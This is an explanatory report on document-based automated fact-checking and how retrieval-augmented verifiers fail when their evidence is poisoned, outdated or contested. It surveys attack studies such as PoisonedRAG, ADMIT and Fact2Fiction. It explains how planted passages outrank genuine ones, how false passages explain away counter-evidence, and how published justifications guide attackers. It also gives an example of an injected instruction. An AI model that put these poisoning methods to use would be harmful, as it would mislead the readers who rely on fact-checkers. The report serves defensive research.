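# Fact verification when the reference documents are poisoned, outdated or contested

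## How document-based fact-checking works

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a factual claim is true. Some early systems judged a claim from its wording and from who had made it. Most current systems search a collection of documents for relevant passages, pass those to a language model, and publish the model's answer. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model answers from documents fetched at the time of the question and relies less on its parametric memory, which is what it retained from training. Parametric memory has a cut-off date and comes without links that a reader could follow. Using documents improves on this, but a checker that answers from them will tend to be wrong when the documents are wrong.

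*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides fact-checking into four stages that most later papers use: claim detection (choosing what to check), evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification production. Bad documents cause errors from the retrieval stage onwards.

### One claim from start to finish

*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) reports how two checkers handled a claim from 2020 that 52 percent of Nigeria's current population lives in urban areas. Human annotators had labelled the claim supported.

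One of the two systems, DEFAME, began by turning the claim into three search queries, including "Nigeria urbanization rate 2020 World Bank". The language model added the year and the World Bank, which don't appear in the claim, because claims often lack the words needed to find evidence for or against them.

The retriever then ranks passages from the evidence corpus by their relevance to each query. The corpus may be the open web or a fixed archive. Chen and colleagues used an archive of saved web pages and took the top five passages for each query.

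To rank passages, the retriever needs a measure of relevance, and most current systems get one from embeddings. An embedding model converts a piece of text into a list of numbers, usually several hundred of them, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Training adjusts the model until texts about the same thing point in nearly the same direction. "Share of Nigerians living in cities" and "Nigeria urban population percentage" have no word in common, yet their arrows should lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the query's arrow *q* and the passage's arrow *d*:

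$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the arrows, so only direction counts. For example, (2, 1) and (4, 2) have a cosine of 1 because they point the same way, while (2, 1) and (−1, 2) are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. Older retrievers can apply the same formula to lists of word counts that give rare words more weight.

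The retriever keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores, the top-k. If *D* is the corpus, the selection is

$$E_k(q)=\underset{S\subseteq D,\;|S|=k}{\arg\max}\;\sum_{d\in S}\cos(q,d)$$

or, in words, the group of *k* passages whose similarities to the query add up to the most. These are the only passages that reach the verifier, the model that reads the claim with its evidence and returns a verdict. When *k* is five, a passage in sixth place might as well not exist.

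For the Nigerian claim, DEFAME's passages put the urban share at 53 to 54 percent, including an estimate of 53.52 percent for 2022. The verifier treated that as close enough and returned "supported". The other checker, SkillCheck, is DEFAME with a set of written procedures that Chen and colleagues distilled from the fact-checking guides of the news agency Agence France-Presse. SkillCheck ran six queries and found a speech of 1 October 2020 in which President Buhari gave the 52 percent figure without supporting statistics. It found no direct figure for 2020 and returned "not enough information". Each system then wrote a justification, the explanation a checker publishes with its verdict.

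SkillCheck's decision in this case was wrong according to the reference label, though Chen and colleagues call it reasonable and perhaps too cautious. Nobody had tampered with the documents. The verdict depended on which passages the search retrieved and how exact a match the verifier required.

### FEVER and AVeriTeC

Much of the research uses one of two benchmarks, and they differ over what counts as evidence.

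*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) uses Wikipedia as its evidence corpus. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting and altering facts from a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. In a separate step, annotators used the opening sections of articles to label each claim supported, refuted or not enough information. For example, a sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island is enough to refute "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". Annotators were told not to use their own knowledge of the world. "Shakira is Canadian" should be labelled "not enough information" even if a sentence describes her as a Colombian singer, since a person can hold two citizenships. A FEVER label therefore records what specific Wikipedia sentences establish about a claim, rather than whether the claim is true.

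*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) moved the task to the open web. Its 4,568 claims come from fact-checks by 50 organisations. Annotators rebuilt each fact-check as a short series of questions and answered them from web pages, using a search tool restricted to pages older than the claim. A different annotator, who saw only the questions and answers, then gave a verdict. The dataset excludes claims on which the two still disagreed after another round. Some newer pages still get through the date restriction because Google's estimates of publication dates are imperfect.

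AVeriTeC also has a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". It covers claims on which sources disagree in good faith because they interpret an event differently, and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. Neither case fits the three older labels well. The new label has proved hard to apply. The benchmark's first baseline system applied it whenever one piece of evidence supported the claim and another refuted it. Even with the annotators' own evidence, the system scored 0.15 on this label (on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, with 1 as the maximum) against 0.74 on "refuted", mainly because it treated harmless context as contradiction. In 2026 Chen and colleagues found a similar error in DEFAME, a later system, which treated a general encouragement to vaccinate and a mandate for American soldiers as conflicting evidence on whether President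 Trump had made vaccines voluntary.

AVeriTeC provides a store of saved web pages so that results are repeatable, with roughly 1,000 pages per claim according to *ClaimCheck* (2025). Its official score credits a verdict only when the system has also found adequate evidence. The 2025 competition capped computing power and allowed about a minute per claim, and its winner scored 0.33, according to the leaderboard reprinted in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025). Scores are higher for verdict accuracy alone, where SkillCheck reached 76.9 percent in 2026 with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

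Retrieval accounts for much of the remaining error. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) gave two Llama 3.1 models evidence picked by human annotators instead of a retriever, and accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points across four benchmarks. On a benchmark of social-media posts about climate, with a corpus of some 394,000 scientific abstracts, the same models did 19 and 24 points worse with retrieved abstracts than with the claim alone. A frontier closed model, tested separately, also did worse with retrieved evidence. Part of that gap is an artefact, because the wording of the claims in this benchmark gives away some of the answers. These failures occurred in ordinary searches of genuine documents that nobody had tried to manipulate.

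### Checkers that plan their own searches

The pipeline described so far runs once, from claim to verdict. Many recent systems are agentic, meaning that a language model selects what to search for and, based on the results, whether to search again. *DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024) has six stages: plan the searches, run them, summarise the results, reason about the claim, choose a verdict and write the justification. If the verdict is "not enough information", the system returns to planning, for up to three rounds in total. AgentFact, the checker in *RW-Post* (2026), also repeats its loop when its confidence in a verdict is low.

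Agentic checkers often split a claim into parts. The InFact system writes sub-questions and answers them in turn, while DEFAME bases each new query on the evidence from the previous round. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) uses a model to label every sub-claim true, false or unresolved, and a language model then combines the labels into one verdict.

*Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why splitting a claim into sub-questions helps. The claim is that Sean Connery refused, in a letter, to appear in an Apple commercial. A search on the whole claim favours pages that repeat the story. An agentic checker also asks what kind of source first published the letter, which leads to Scoopertino, a satirical site that makes up news about Apple. The retriever is unlikely to return a false page about the letter itself for that sub-question,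 because the page is of little use in answering it. But He and colleagues still misled both InFact and DEFAME with false documents aimed at the sub-questions.

### A verdict can follow from its documents and still be false

In every one of these designs the final step has the same form. The verifier *V* takes the claim *c* and the retrieved evidence, and returns a verdict *y*:

$$y=V(c,E_k)$$

A verifier judges a claim about Nigeria using only passages about Nigeria. Its verdict is faithful if it follows from those passages and true if it matches the world, and it can be wrong in either respect.

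A fact-checking system can reach a true verdict without faithful support, or draw a bad inference from an accurate document. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a claim about the vitamins in dandelion greens, it returned the right verdict but backed it with a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist. In a case from Chen and colleagues, DEFAME read an accurate account of the judge Amy Coney Barrett holding up a blank notepad at her Senate hearing, and took it as proof that she had made a remark about her seven children and stupid questions. A better verifier would avoid the second error.

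Better reading alone will not fix the opposite case, where the inference is sound but the document is false. If all five passages about Nigeria gave an urban share of 35 percent, a careful verifier would cite them correctly but wrongly refute the claim. The field has mostly set this possibility aside. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) states the working assumption: "Evidence documents are assumed to be factual". Schlichtkrull and colleagues were more guarded about AVeriTeC, writing that its labels relate only to the evidence their annotators found. They also counted 85 answers that rely on sites in public lists of misinformation sources.

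Evidence can be wrong, or unsuited to the claim being checked, in several ways, and the Nigerian claim illustrates three. Poisoned evidence consists of documents that someone planted or altered to produce a wrong verdict, such as a made-up census bulletin giving 35 percent, posted where a checker will find it. Stale evidence is genuine and was once correct, but no longer applies. President Buhari's 2020 speech may have been accurate on the day, but it is stale for anyone who wants to know the urban share now. Contested evidence consists of documents that disagree although nobody planted any of them to deceive the verifier. For example, two statistical offices that define urban areas differently can honestly publish different urban shares for the same year. Some cases are harder to classify. The Scoopertino story is false, but its writers meant to amuse people and had no verifier in mind,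 so this report treats a conflict between it and an honest report as contested evidence.

Relevance ranking does not detect poisoned, outdated or contested documents, because the cosine formula compares a query with a passage and has no term for who wrote the passage, when, or whether it is true. The made-up bulletin, the old speech and the rival estimate all score well because they are all about Nigeria's urban population. They may outrank better evidence, since a document that repeats a claim nearly word for word scores higher than a table of figures from which a reader could work out that the claim is false. Judging documents by their style does not help much either. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) reviews work showing that true and false claims generally look alike on the surface, and that people who try to spot deception from the text alone do no better than chance.

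### False content and hidden instructions

Security research on language models has focused more on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text, hoping that a model will follow them when it reads the page. Schlichtkrull separates this from what he calls an attack by content, in which the document contains no instructions, only false, slanted or incomplete information. His example is a pair of notices aimed at an AI agent that buys airline tickets, both offering a ticket for £100. One contains an injected command to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other contains a promise to refund 90 percent of the price after three days. The same wording is useful information if the seller means it and an attack if not.

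Defences against injection look for commands. Developers can train a model to notice when a retrieved document contains instructions that the user never gave, but this filter would miss the refund offer, which contains no instructions. Schlichtkrull showed misleading documents to 19 models from 2024 and 2025 and asked whether to include them in a summary for a user. Every model chose to include more than half.

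Retrieval widens the difference between injected instructions and false content. He and colleagues point out that an injected instruction usually has little to do with the subject of the claim, so a semantic search rarely returns it, and that rewording retrieved text before the verifier reads it makes many of the remaining instructions ineffective. A false statement about the claim is on topic and keeps its meaning when reworded. An attacker can put both in one document, but false content is the harder problem for a fact-checker because the verifier's job is to weigh statements about the claim.

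Defences have not kept up with attacks on fact-checking systems. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) catalogued 53 published attacks, of which 38 tamper with the claim, 13 with the evidence, and two with both. They found matching defences for 13 of the 53 attacks, but for only two of the 13 attacks on evidence. One of those two buries the useful articles under neutral ones on the same subject, and the other deletes information from good evidence. Neither plants a false statement, so the survey lists no matching defence for fabricated evidence.

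That count needs some care because many of the attacks predate the current generation of language models, and their developers tested them on smaller systems such as BERT. The survey also covers only work on fact-checking, so it leaves out defences that other researchers have built for question-answering systems with the same retrieve-and-read design.

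## How planted documents get retrieved

Most of the work on planted documents comes from research on question answering. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions a planted text must meet. The retriever must place it in the top-k results for the attacker's target question (the retrieval condition), and the text must then lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition). The paper's example is a short passage reporting that Tim Cook has left Apple to run OpenAI. The attack fails if the retriever doesn't return the passage, or if the model reads it and still answers correctly.

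The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question matches it perfectly but contains no answer, while a persuasive false story may use different wording from the question. Zou and colleagues therefore gave each planted text one part for each condition, and they also tested texts with a part missing. In the main test, they planted five texts for each of 100 questions among 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and the model PaLM 2 answered each question from the five top-ranked texts.

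| Planted text | Share of planted texts in the top five | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question and nothing else | 100% | 3% |
| Meaningless strings tuned to the retriever | 99% | 1% |
| A false passage with no part aimed at retrieval | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts together | 96% | 97% |

On a second set of questions, HotpotQA, the retriever returned 99 percent of the false passages even without the part meant to get them retrieved. A false passage can be retrieved simply because it is on the right subject.

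The full attack succeeded 88 to 99 percent of the time across three corpora and eight language models, all from 2023 or earlier. Those rates may not hold for current models. The retrieval figures should stay accurate for longer because they do not depend on which language model reads the passages. They also carry over to fact-checking, where the retriever returned 98 percent of the planted texts in a test on 100 FEVER claims.

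### Why a large corpus gives little protection

FEVER's corpus holds about 5.4 million passages. Five planted ones make up a tiny part of it:

$$\frac{5}{5{,}400{,}000}\approx 0.93\ \text{per million}$$

A retriever returns the highest-scoring passages, so five planted passages that outscore the genuine ones fill all of a top-5 list, or half of a top-10 list. If five passages were drawn at random instead, the chance of drawing even one planted passage would be about 1 in 216,000. With retrieval, the poison ratio, the share of the evidence shown to the verifier that is poisoned, can be 100 or 50 percent even though more than 99.9999 percent of the corpus is clean. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used these settings on four fact-checking benchmarks and got at least 99 percent of its planted passages into the top ten.

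What an attacker has to beat can be written down exactly. Let $s_j$ be the *j*-th highest similarity between the query and any genuine passage. For all *m* planted passages to enter a top-k list, the weakest of them, $p$, must satisfy

$$\cos(q,p) > s_{k-m+1}$$

To enter a top-5 list, a single planted passage only needs to outscore the fifth-best genuine passage. To fill the list, five planted passages must all outscore the best genuine one, and to take half of a top-10 list, they must all outscore the sixth-best. The size of the corpus doesn't directly affect these conditions. Adding a million passages about football makes no difference to a claim about Nigerian cities unless one of them outscores the genuine passage that the planted ones have to beat.

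Larger corpora tend to hold more text on any given subject, so planted texts face more competition, but their retrieval rate falls slowly as the corpus grows. When Zou and colleagues moved the Natural Questions test from 2.7 million passages to a 21-million-passage copy of Wikipedia, the share of planted texts in the top five fell from 96 to 95 percent. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, allowed only one planted text per question and saw a larger decline. The text reached the top ten for 84.6 percent of questions in a corpus of 361,000 passages and for 74.2 percent in a sampled test built on 21 million. Stronger competition is the likely reason, though the drop was only about ten points for a corpus 58 times larger.

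Reading more passages helps somewhat more, because the additional passages are genuine once the planted ones run out. If five texts are planted and the system retrieves 50, at most 10 percent of what it reads is planted. The attack by Zou and colleagues still succeeded on 41 percent of the HotpotQA questions.

### Who can write to the corpus

All these experiments assume that the attacker can add text to the corpus. On the open web, anyone can publish a page, though a search engine must then index it and rank it well. To add text to a company's private archive, an attacker would need an insider or a source that the company copies from without checking.

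In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how vulnerable some widely used datasets are to poisoning. They studied data for training models, but the two methods they describe also matter for retrieval. The first is to buy expired web domains. Many image datasets are only lists of addresses, and each user downloads the images afresh. When the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anybody can buy it and decide what those addresses return. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues bought a few such domains to count the downloads, served no images from them, and found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in the two datasets they examined. A fact-checker that stores links and fetches the pages later is vulnerable in the same way, while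 one that keeps saved copies, as AVeriTeC does, is safe from later changes of ownership.

The second route is Wikipedia, which many corpora copy from periodic snapshots. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever a page contained when it was copied, and the copying followed a predictable schedule. Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of edit records, without making any edits themselves, to estimate that an attacker could have got false text into 6.5 percent of English articles. Among other language editions, many with fewer editors, the median was 8.2 percent and the highest was 25.3 percent. These estimates leave out rate limits and account blocks, which would stop an attacker long before that scale.

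The number of planted documents hardly matters for retrieval. An attacker who wants one wrong verdict may need only one article on the right subject, whereas Carlini and colleagues had to replace 1,000 training images to corrupt an image model in their experiment.

Some of these gaps have since narrowed. Six of the datasets now publish cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that change whenever a file changes, so anyone downloading the data can reject altered files. However, harmless changes also break the match. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed holding each snapshot for a day and including the repairs that trusted editors make in that time. They estimated that editors catch about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90 percent within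 a day.

A one-day delay would not stop editors who are willing to wait. Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, cite the Croatian Wikipedia, where nationalist bias persisted for at least ten years, and employees of a medical device company who rewrote articles to favour treatments that used its product.

### Competition from genuine documents

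Once a false document is in the corpus, it competes with every other document on the same subject. In an early test, Du and colleagues used GROVER, a language model trained on news articles, to write ten articles for each FEVER claim that a verifier should refute or leave unresolved. They added the resulting passages, about a million in all, to 5.4 million from Wikipedia. Three verifiers had labelled 71 to 76 percent of the claims correctly before the synthetic articles were added, and 29 to 52 percent afterwards. To check that the false content was responsible, and not just the loss of good evidence, they replaced the poisoned passages with random genuine ones. The drop in accuracy was then only about 7 points.

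The researchers also tried 74 million human-written documents, gathered from online news by keyword. At least one of these matched 99 percent of the claims, yet accuracy fell by only about 3 points. The difference arose when the system selected individual sentences, where the selection rate was 65 percent for GROVER's text and 17 percent for the news. A small collection written for the claims did far more damage than one 74 times its size that was mostly about other subjects. The comparison slightly overstates GROVER's advantage, because FEVER's claims are minor facts that few people would bother to lie about in print.

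Du and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker had other advantages. GROVER was given the exact claim as its headline and copied it outright in about 20 percent of cases. FEVER's document search also matches names to article titles, and Du and colleagues assumed that it would retrieve a synthetic article with a suitable title. On SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, the search used the documents' text and still retrieved the synthetic articles, although they did not read like scientific abstracts.

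An attacker can also help a planted document outrank genuine documents by altering them. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2023) distinguishes planting, which introduces false evidence, from camouflaging, which alters true evidence so that the system can no longer find or use it. A camouflaged sentence might contain characters that look normal to a person but not to software, or it might be an accurate paraphrase that leaves out the one relevant detail. In the condition above, planting adds a high score and camouflaging lowers $s_j$.

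Camouflage requires control of the page that holds the truth, whereas planting requires only somewhere to publish. Abdelnabi and Fritz tested both attacks on a verifier called KGAT, using FEVER. Its accuracy on true claims fell from 89 percent to about 40 when camouflaged sentences replaced the originals, but only to 88 when they were added beside them, because the untouched sentences still ranked well. Planting worked almost as well without removing the originals, lowering accuracy on false claims from 71 percent to 51, compared with 49 when the planted sentences replaced them. In a stronger version of the planting attack, a single added sentence lowered accuracy to 44 percent.

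Both results are partly due to the FEVER dataset, where many claims have very little genuine evidence for a planted document to outrank. A planted document would face more competition on a widely reported event, and the least on subjects with few reliable pages, known as data voids.

### Guessing the query

The attacker must also anticipate what the system will search for, but need not predict the exact wording, because a retriever that matches by meaning can find false passages as easily as true ones. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each target question after they had planted their texts. The share of planted texts in the top five results fell from 96 to 83 percent on Natural Questions and from 89 to 70 percent on MS MARCO, a set of web searches, but did not fall on HotpotQA. Abdelnabi and Fritz reworded FEVER claims and found their planting attacks about as effective as before.

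Attackers can get planted text retrieved even when they know only part of the query. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) varied how much of the query the attacker knew, with five planted passages per query. When the attacker knew two randomly chosen terms, planted text reached the top ten results for 51 percent of SciFact's claims, and with four terms it did so for 94 percent. SciFact has only about 5,000 abstracts, so these numbers would probably be lower in a corpus with more competing documents.

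An attacker can predict the query more easily in fact-checking than in most question answering, because the claim is already in circulation and the attacker may have spread it. Agentic checkers write their own queries, but they base them on the claim, and the attacker in *Fact2Fiction* anticipated them.

An attacker can also do without a guess. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) summarises work by Zhong and colleagues (2023), who tuned 50 passages to a retriever and reached a success rate above 94 percent, where success meant only that the retriever returned a planted passage. The attack also carried over to queries from other subject areas. These passages are the meaningless strings in the second row of the table, which misled PaLM 2 on 1 percent of questions. For newer retrievers built on large language models, *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*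 (2026) reports that attack success varied substantially with the retriever, the dataset and the number of planted documents, so these retrievers are not uniformly safer.

### Generative engine optimisation

Like attackers, honest businesses want AI search engines to mention their pages. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, coined the term generative engine optimisation for rewriting web content to make it more visible in answers that a language model composes from search results. They measured visibility mainly by the share of an answer's words attributed to a given source, giving more weight to words near the top.

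"GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" tested whether rewriting a web page makes it more visible in AI-generated answers. For each of 10,000 queries, the system took the top five Google results, a language model rewrote one of them, and GPT-3.5 composed an answer from all five. The best rewrites raised the page's visibility in the answer by up to 40 percent. Adding citations, quotations and statistics worked well. On the commercial engine Perplexity, the gains reached 37 percent.

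In the main benchmark, the 40 percent gain was in how much the model used the rewritten page, which was already among the five retrieved. It doesn't measure how easily a page can get into an AI answer, though people often quote it as if it did. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), most later research also fixes the set of candidate documents in advance. Testing the retrieval step means putting pages online and seeing which ones the engines pick up, as *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) does with rewritten product pages for 80 fictional brands.

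The same techniques work for false content. In *GPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the hostile version GEO poisoning, in which someone publishes many search-friendly pages around a target claim. It can't be distinguished from marketing on technical grounds alone, because both consist of publishing pages and making them easy to find.

### From five planted texts to one

Since 2024, researchers have tried to poison systems with fewer planted texts and less knowledge of the target. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) cut the number to one per question. The attacker then needs less write access, and the attack is harder to notice because there is no cluster of similar pages. But the attacker also loses the advantage of having several texts that support the false answer. Qian reran the PoisonedRAG attack with a single text per question and had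 GPT-4 judge whether the answer endorsed the false claim, whereas Zou and colleagues had only checked for the false answer as a string. With the same small Llama 2 model, the success rate was 48 percent instead of 97. The corpus and the target answers also differed, so the number of texts explains only part of the gap.

Newer planted texts are also more readable. In a small study by Qian, reviewers rated 78 percent of passages from Qian's attack as likely to get past a site's moderators, compared with 12 percent of passages made by the method of Zhong and colleagues. Attackers also don't need to know which retriever a system uses. *VerTox* (2026) trained a language model to write fluent false documents that rank well in one retriever, and they also ranked well in retrievers of other designs, including commercial embedding models. Qian's texts did somewhat worse with unfamiliar retrievers,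 reaching the top ten for 65 percent of questions on average, compared with 85 percent for the retriever they were built for.

Even with the familiar retriever, the Llama 2 model gave the false answer to only 57.5 percent of questions. When the planted text reached the top ten, the model still did not give the false answer in roughly a third of cases.

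## How planted evidence changes verdicts

A planted passage that reaches the top-k usually appears alongside genuine ones, so a verifier can return the wrong verdict even when it has the right evidence. Verifiers also make this kind of error without an attacker. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traced the reference evidence through a fact-checking system and found that the verifier had all of that evidence in 56 of the system's 62 errors on claims with evidence. An attacker tries to make such errors more likely and to control which wrong verdict the verifier returns.

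### Why a false passage can outweigh genuine ones

Wu and colleagues designed their attack, ADMIT, for a verifier that also reads genuine evidence. One of their targets was the false claim "The Netherlands capital is not Amsterdam". Flat denials, pseudo-legal arguments and stories about historical reforms all failed. The passage that worked described Amsterdam as the constitutional capital but The Hague, where the government sits, as the capital in practice, so a verifier could accept everything in the genuine passages and still return "supported".

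Planted passages are much more effective when they explain away the counter-evidence. In a test on FEVER, Wu and colleagues removed the parts of their method that take genuine evidence into account. The retriever returned almost as many planted passages as before, but the attack's success rate against o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell by about 32 points. The full attack also beat PoisonedRAG by 13.8 points on average, although the retriever found nearly all the planted passages from both.

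Most of the cases that the weakened attack lost ended in "not enough information". Wu and colleagues suggest that passages written independently may have contradicted each other. Passages that agree look like corroboration, even if one person wrote them all, but false passages that contradict each other give the verifier a reason to abstain. The experiment removed several parts of the method at once, so it can't isolate the effect of these contradictions.

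False passages can also be more specific than genuine ones. To support the false claim that KFC has no store in Kentucky, one model invented a state regulation dated July 2023 and another invented a magazine article with a full reference. Few people would write an article to establish that KFC has restaurants in Kentucky, so a genuine passage may only imply it. Wu and colleagues suspect that a genuine passage often leaves a claim open when read alone, while the passages they generated are written to settle it.

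### Results with one to five planted passages

Wu and colleagues tested ADMIT on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, climate and health. They took 100 claims from each, half true and half false, all of which GPT-4o had judged correctly from genuine passages. They then planted up to five passages per claim and counted an attack as successful only when the verifier returned the opposite verdict, so "not enough information" counted as a failure.

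With five planted passages, the success rate across 11 models averaged 86 percent when the retriever returned five passages and 75 percent when it returned ten, at least half of which were genuine. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks, calculated from the published results.

| Verifier | 1 planted, 5 retrieved | 5 planted, 5 retrieved | 5 planted, 10 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 84% | 68% |
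| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| o1-mini (reasoning model) | 47% | 79% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 46% | 87% | 71% |
| QwQ (reasoning model) | 51% | 86% | 78% |
| All 11 models | 46% | 86% | 75% |

A single planted passage reversed nearly half of the verdicts. When the retriever returned five passages, the second planted passage increased the share of reversed verdicts by 17 percentage points on average, the third and fourth by 5 and 3, and the fifth by 16. With five planted passages, all the retrieved passages can be planted, leaving the verifier with no genuine evidence. When the retriever returned ten passages, there was no such jump, and each planted passage after the second added less than 6 points.

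The three reasoning models were not clearly safer than the others. They did no better than GPT-4o against a single planted passage. Against five planted passages, with ten passages retrieved, only o1-mini did better than GPT-4o. All 11 models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates are for an older generation, but the newer models discussed below were also misled by planted evidence.

Planted evidence is most likely to change a model's verdict on claims that the model can't settle from memory or from genuine evidence, which are also the claims for which people most need a fact-checker. On separate sets of FEVER claims, Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts without documents and with genuine ones. The attack succeeded 52 percent of the time when both verdicts were correct, 75 percent when one was "supported" and the other "refuted", and 98 percent when both were "not enough information".

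The attack can fail even when the verifier retrieves the planted text. Three verifiers checking the claim that Tuvalu's sea level isn't rising received the same planted passage about a leaked ministry report. Llama 3.3 70B accepted the report, while GPT-4o and o1-mini mentioned it but based their verdicts on the genuine evidence of rising seas. Adding more false passages can backfire by making a verifier abstain. With five planted and five retrieved passages, GPT-4o returned the attacker's verdict on 81 of the 100 FEVER claims and abstained on another 10. Abstaining is a reasonable response to conflicting documents, but it may be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop a true claim from being confirmed.

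Letting the model run its own searches did not help. Wu and colleagues built an agent on GPT-4o that alternates between reasoning and searching, and the attack succeeded against it 88 to 94 percent of the time. On three of the four benchmarks, the attack succeeded more often against the agent than against GPT-4o with a single search. The agent wrote its own queries, but at least 98 percent of the planted passages still turned up in its results.

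In every successful attack, the justification also stated the false verdict. For the true claim that the rapper Jay-Z approved of *The Grey Album*, o1-mini returned "refuted" and explained that his team had issued a cease-and-desist order. Some justifications, however, supported the verdict poorly. In one FEVER case, o1-mini returned "refuted" with an explanation that agreed with the genuine evidence and rejected the planted passage. A reader of that explanation could have spotted the error, but a website that displays only the label would have published the attacker's verdict.

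### How splitting a claim helps, and how attackers adapt

ADMIT's agent searched in a fairly simple way. In a study by He and colleagues, the researchers attacked two more elaborate checkers, DEFAME and InFact, which split claims into parts. For comparison, they added a simple checker that searches once with the whole claim. Each AVeriTeC claim they used had its own collection of about 820 saved documents, and they planted false documents equal to 1 to 8 percent of that number. GPT-4o-mini ran both the checkers and the attacks.

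Splitting a claim into sub-questions weakens a generic attack in two ways. False passages about the whole claim rank poorly in searches about its parts, as in the Sean Connery example, and the ones that are retrieved often don't answer the sub-question. At the 8 percent level, PoisonedRAG reversed 57 percent of the simple checker's verdicts but only 42 percent of DEFAME's and 45 percent of InFact's.

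Fact2Fiction, the attack by He and colleagues, recovers most of that loss by predicting the sub-questions and supplying false evidence for each.

| Checker | PoisonedRAG, 1% planted | Fact2Fiction, 1% planted | PoisonedRAG, 8% planted | Fact2Fiction, 8% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 42.4% | 43.4% | 57.4% | 65.7% |
| DEFAME | 33.5% | 42.4% | 42.4% | 63.6% |
| InFact | 35.8% | 46.0% | 45.3% | 59.9% |

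An attack may need little false evidence to change a verdict. At the 1 percent level, only a quarter of what InFact retrieved under the Fact2Fiction attack was planted, yet the attack reversed 46 percent of InFact's verdicts. PoisonedRAG got almost the same share of planted text into the results but reversed 36 percent. The difference came from which parts of the claim the false documents addressed. Counting abstentions and "conflicting evidence" as well as reversals, Fact2Fiction made InFact wrong on 65 percent of the claims it had previously judged correctly.

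### What published justifications give an attacker

Fact2Fiction also uses the justification a checker publishes with its verdict. He et al. assume that, before planting evidence, the attacker can submit a claim and read the answer, as anyone can with a public fact-checking bot.

One example is the false claim that New Zealand's new Food Bill bans gardening. The checker had refuted it, explaining that the bill puts minor limits on community gardening but leaves people free to grow food for themselves and to trade it. An attacker can use this explanation to decide what to contradict. A general statement that the bill restricts gardening would not undermine the checker's reasoning, while a false report of strict registration rules for sharing and trading food would contradict it directly. The explanation also shows which sub-questions matter, so the attacker can see that false evidence about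 the bill's wording would be more useful than false evidence about the public's reaction.

He and colleagues measured these two uses separately. Knowing which sub-questions to concentrate on added up to 12.4 points, raising Fact2Fiction from 33.6 to 46.0 percent on InFact at the 1 percent level. Without that knowledge, Fact2Fiction did no better there than PoisonedRAG. Contradicting the checker's stated reasons added only 2.6 points in the same test. The gain on InFact from knowing where to concentrate shrank to 3 points at the 8 percent level, where the attacker has more planted documents and less need to choose among sub-questions.

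He and colleagues call this a trade-off between transparency and security. One response would be to publish verdicts without reasons, but this would leave readers much less informed. Someone who saw only "refuted" beside the Food Bill claim would not learn that the bill does limit community gardening, and could not judge whether the checker had understood the claim. Readers also could not catch the errors that justifications reveal, such as the o1-mini explanation that contradicted its verdict. If a planted page had caused the error, nobody outside the organisation could find that page and report it.

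Hiding a fact-checker's justifications would probably improve security only slightly. ADMIT used no justifications from its targets, and its passages, written using GPT-4o in place of the target model, also worked against the other ten models. The code for DEFAME and InFact is public, so an attacker could run either system privately and read its explanations. Hiding only the checker's list of sub-questions would also help little, because Fact2Fiction writes its own and could still use the published reasons to identify which matter most and what to contradict.

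Hiding justifications prevents all readers from using them to check a verdict, while a determined attacker can largely make up for the lost advantage by planting a few more documents. Relying on justifications still has drawbacks, because they can make a false verdict more convincing and they help only readers who follow the sources.

### Replacing one, two or three documents

ADMIT and Fact2Fiction vary how many false documents exist, but the retriever determines how many the verifier reads. In GPE, Wang and colleagues controlled that number directly by supplying three documents with each of 638 claims and replacing none, one, two or all three with false ones. The claims cover politics, celebrities, science, medicine, history and everyday life. The verifier chose from six labels: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false and uncertain.

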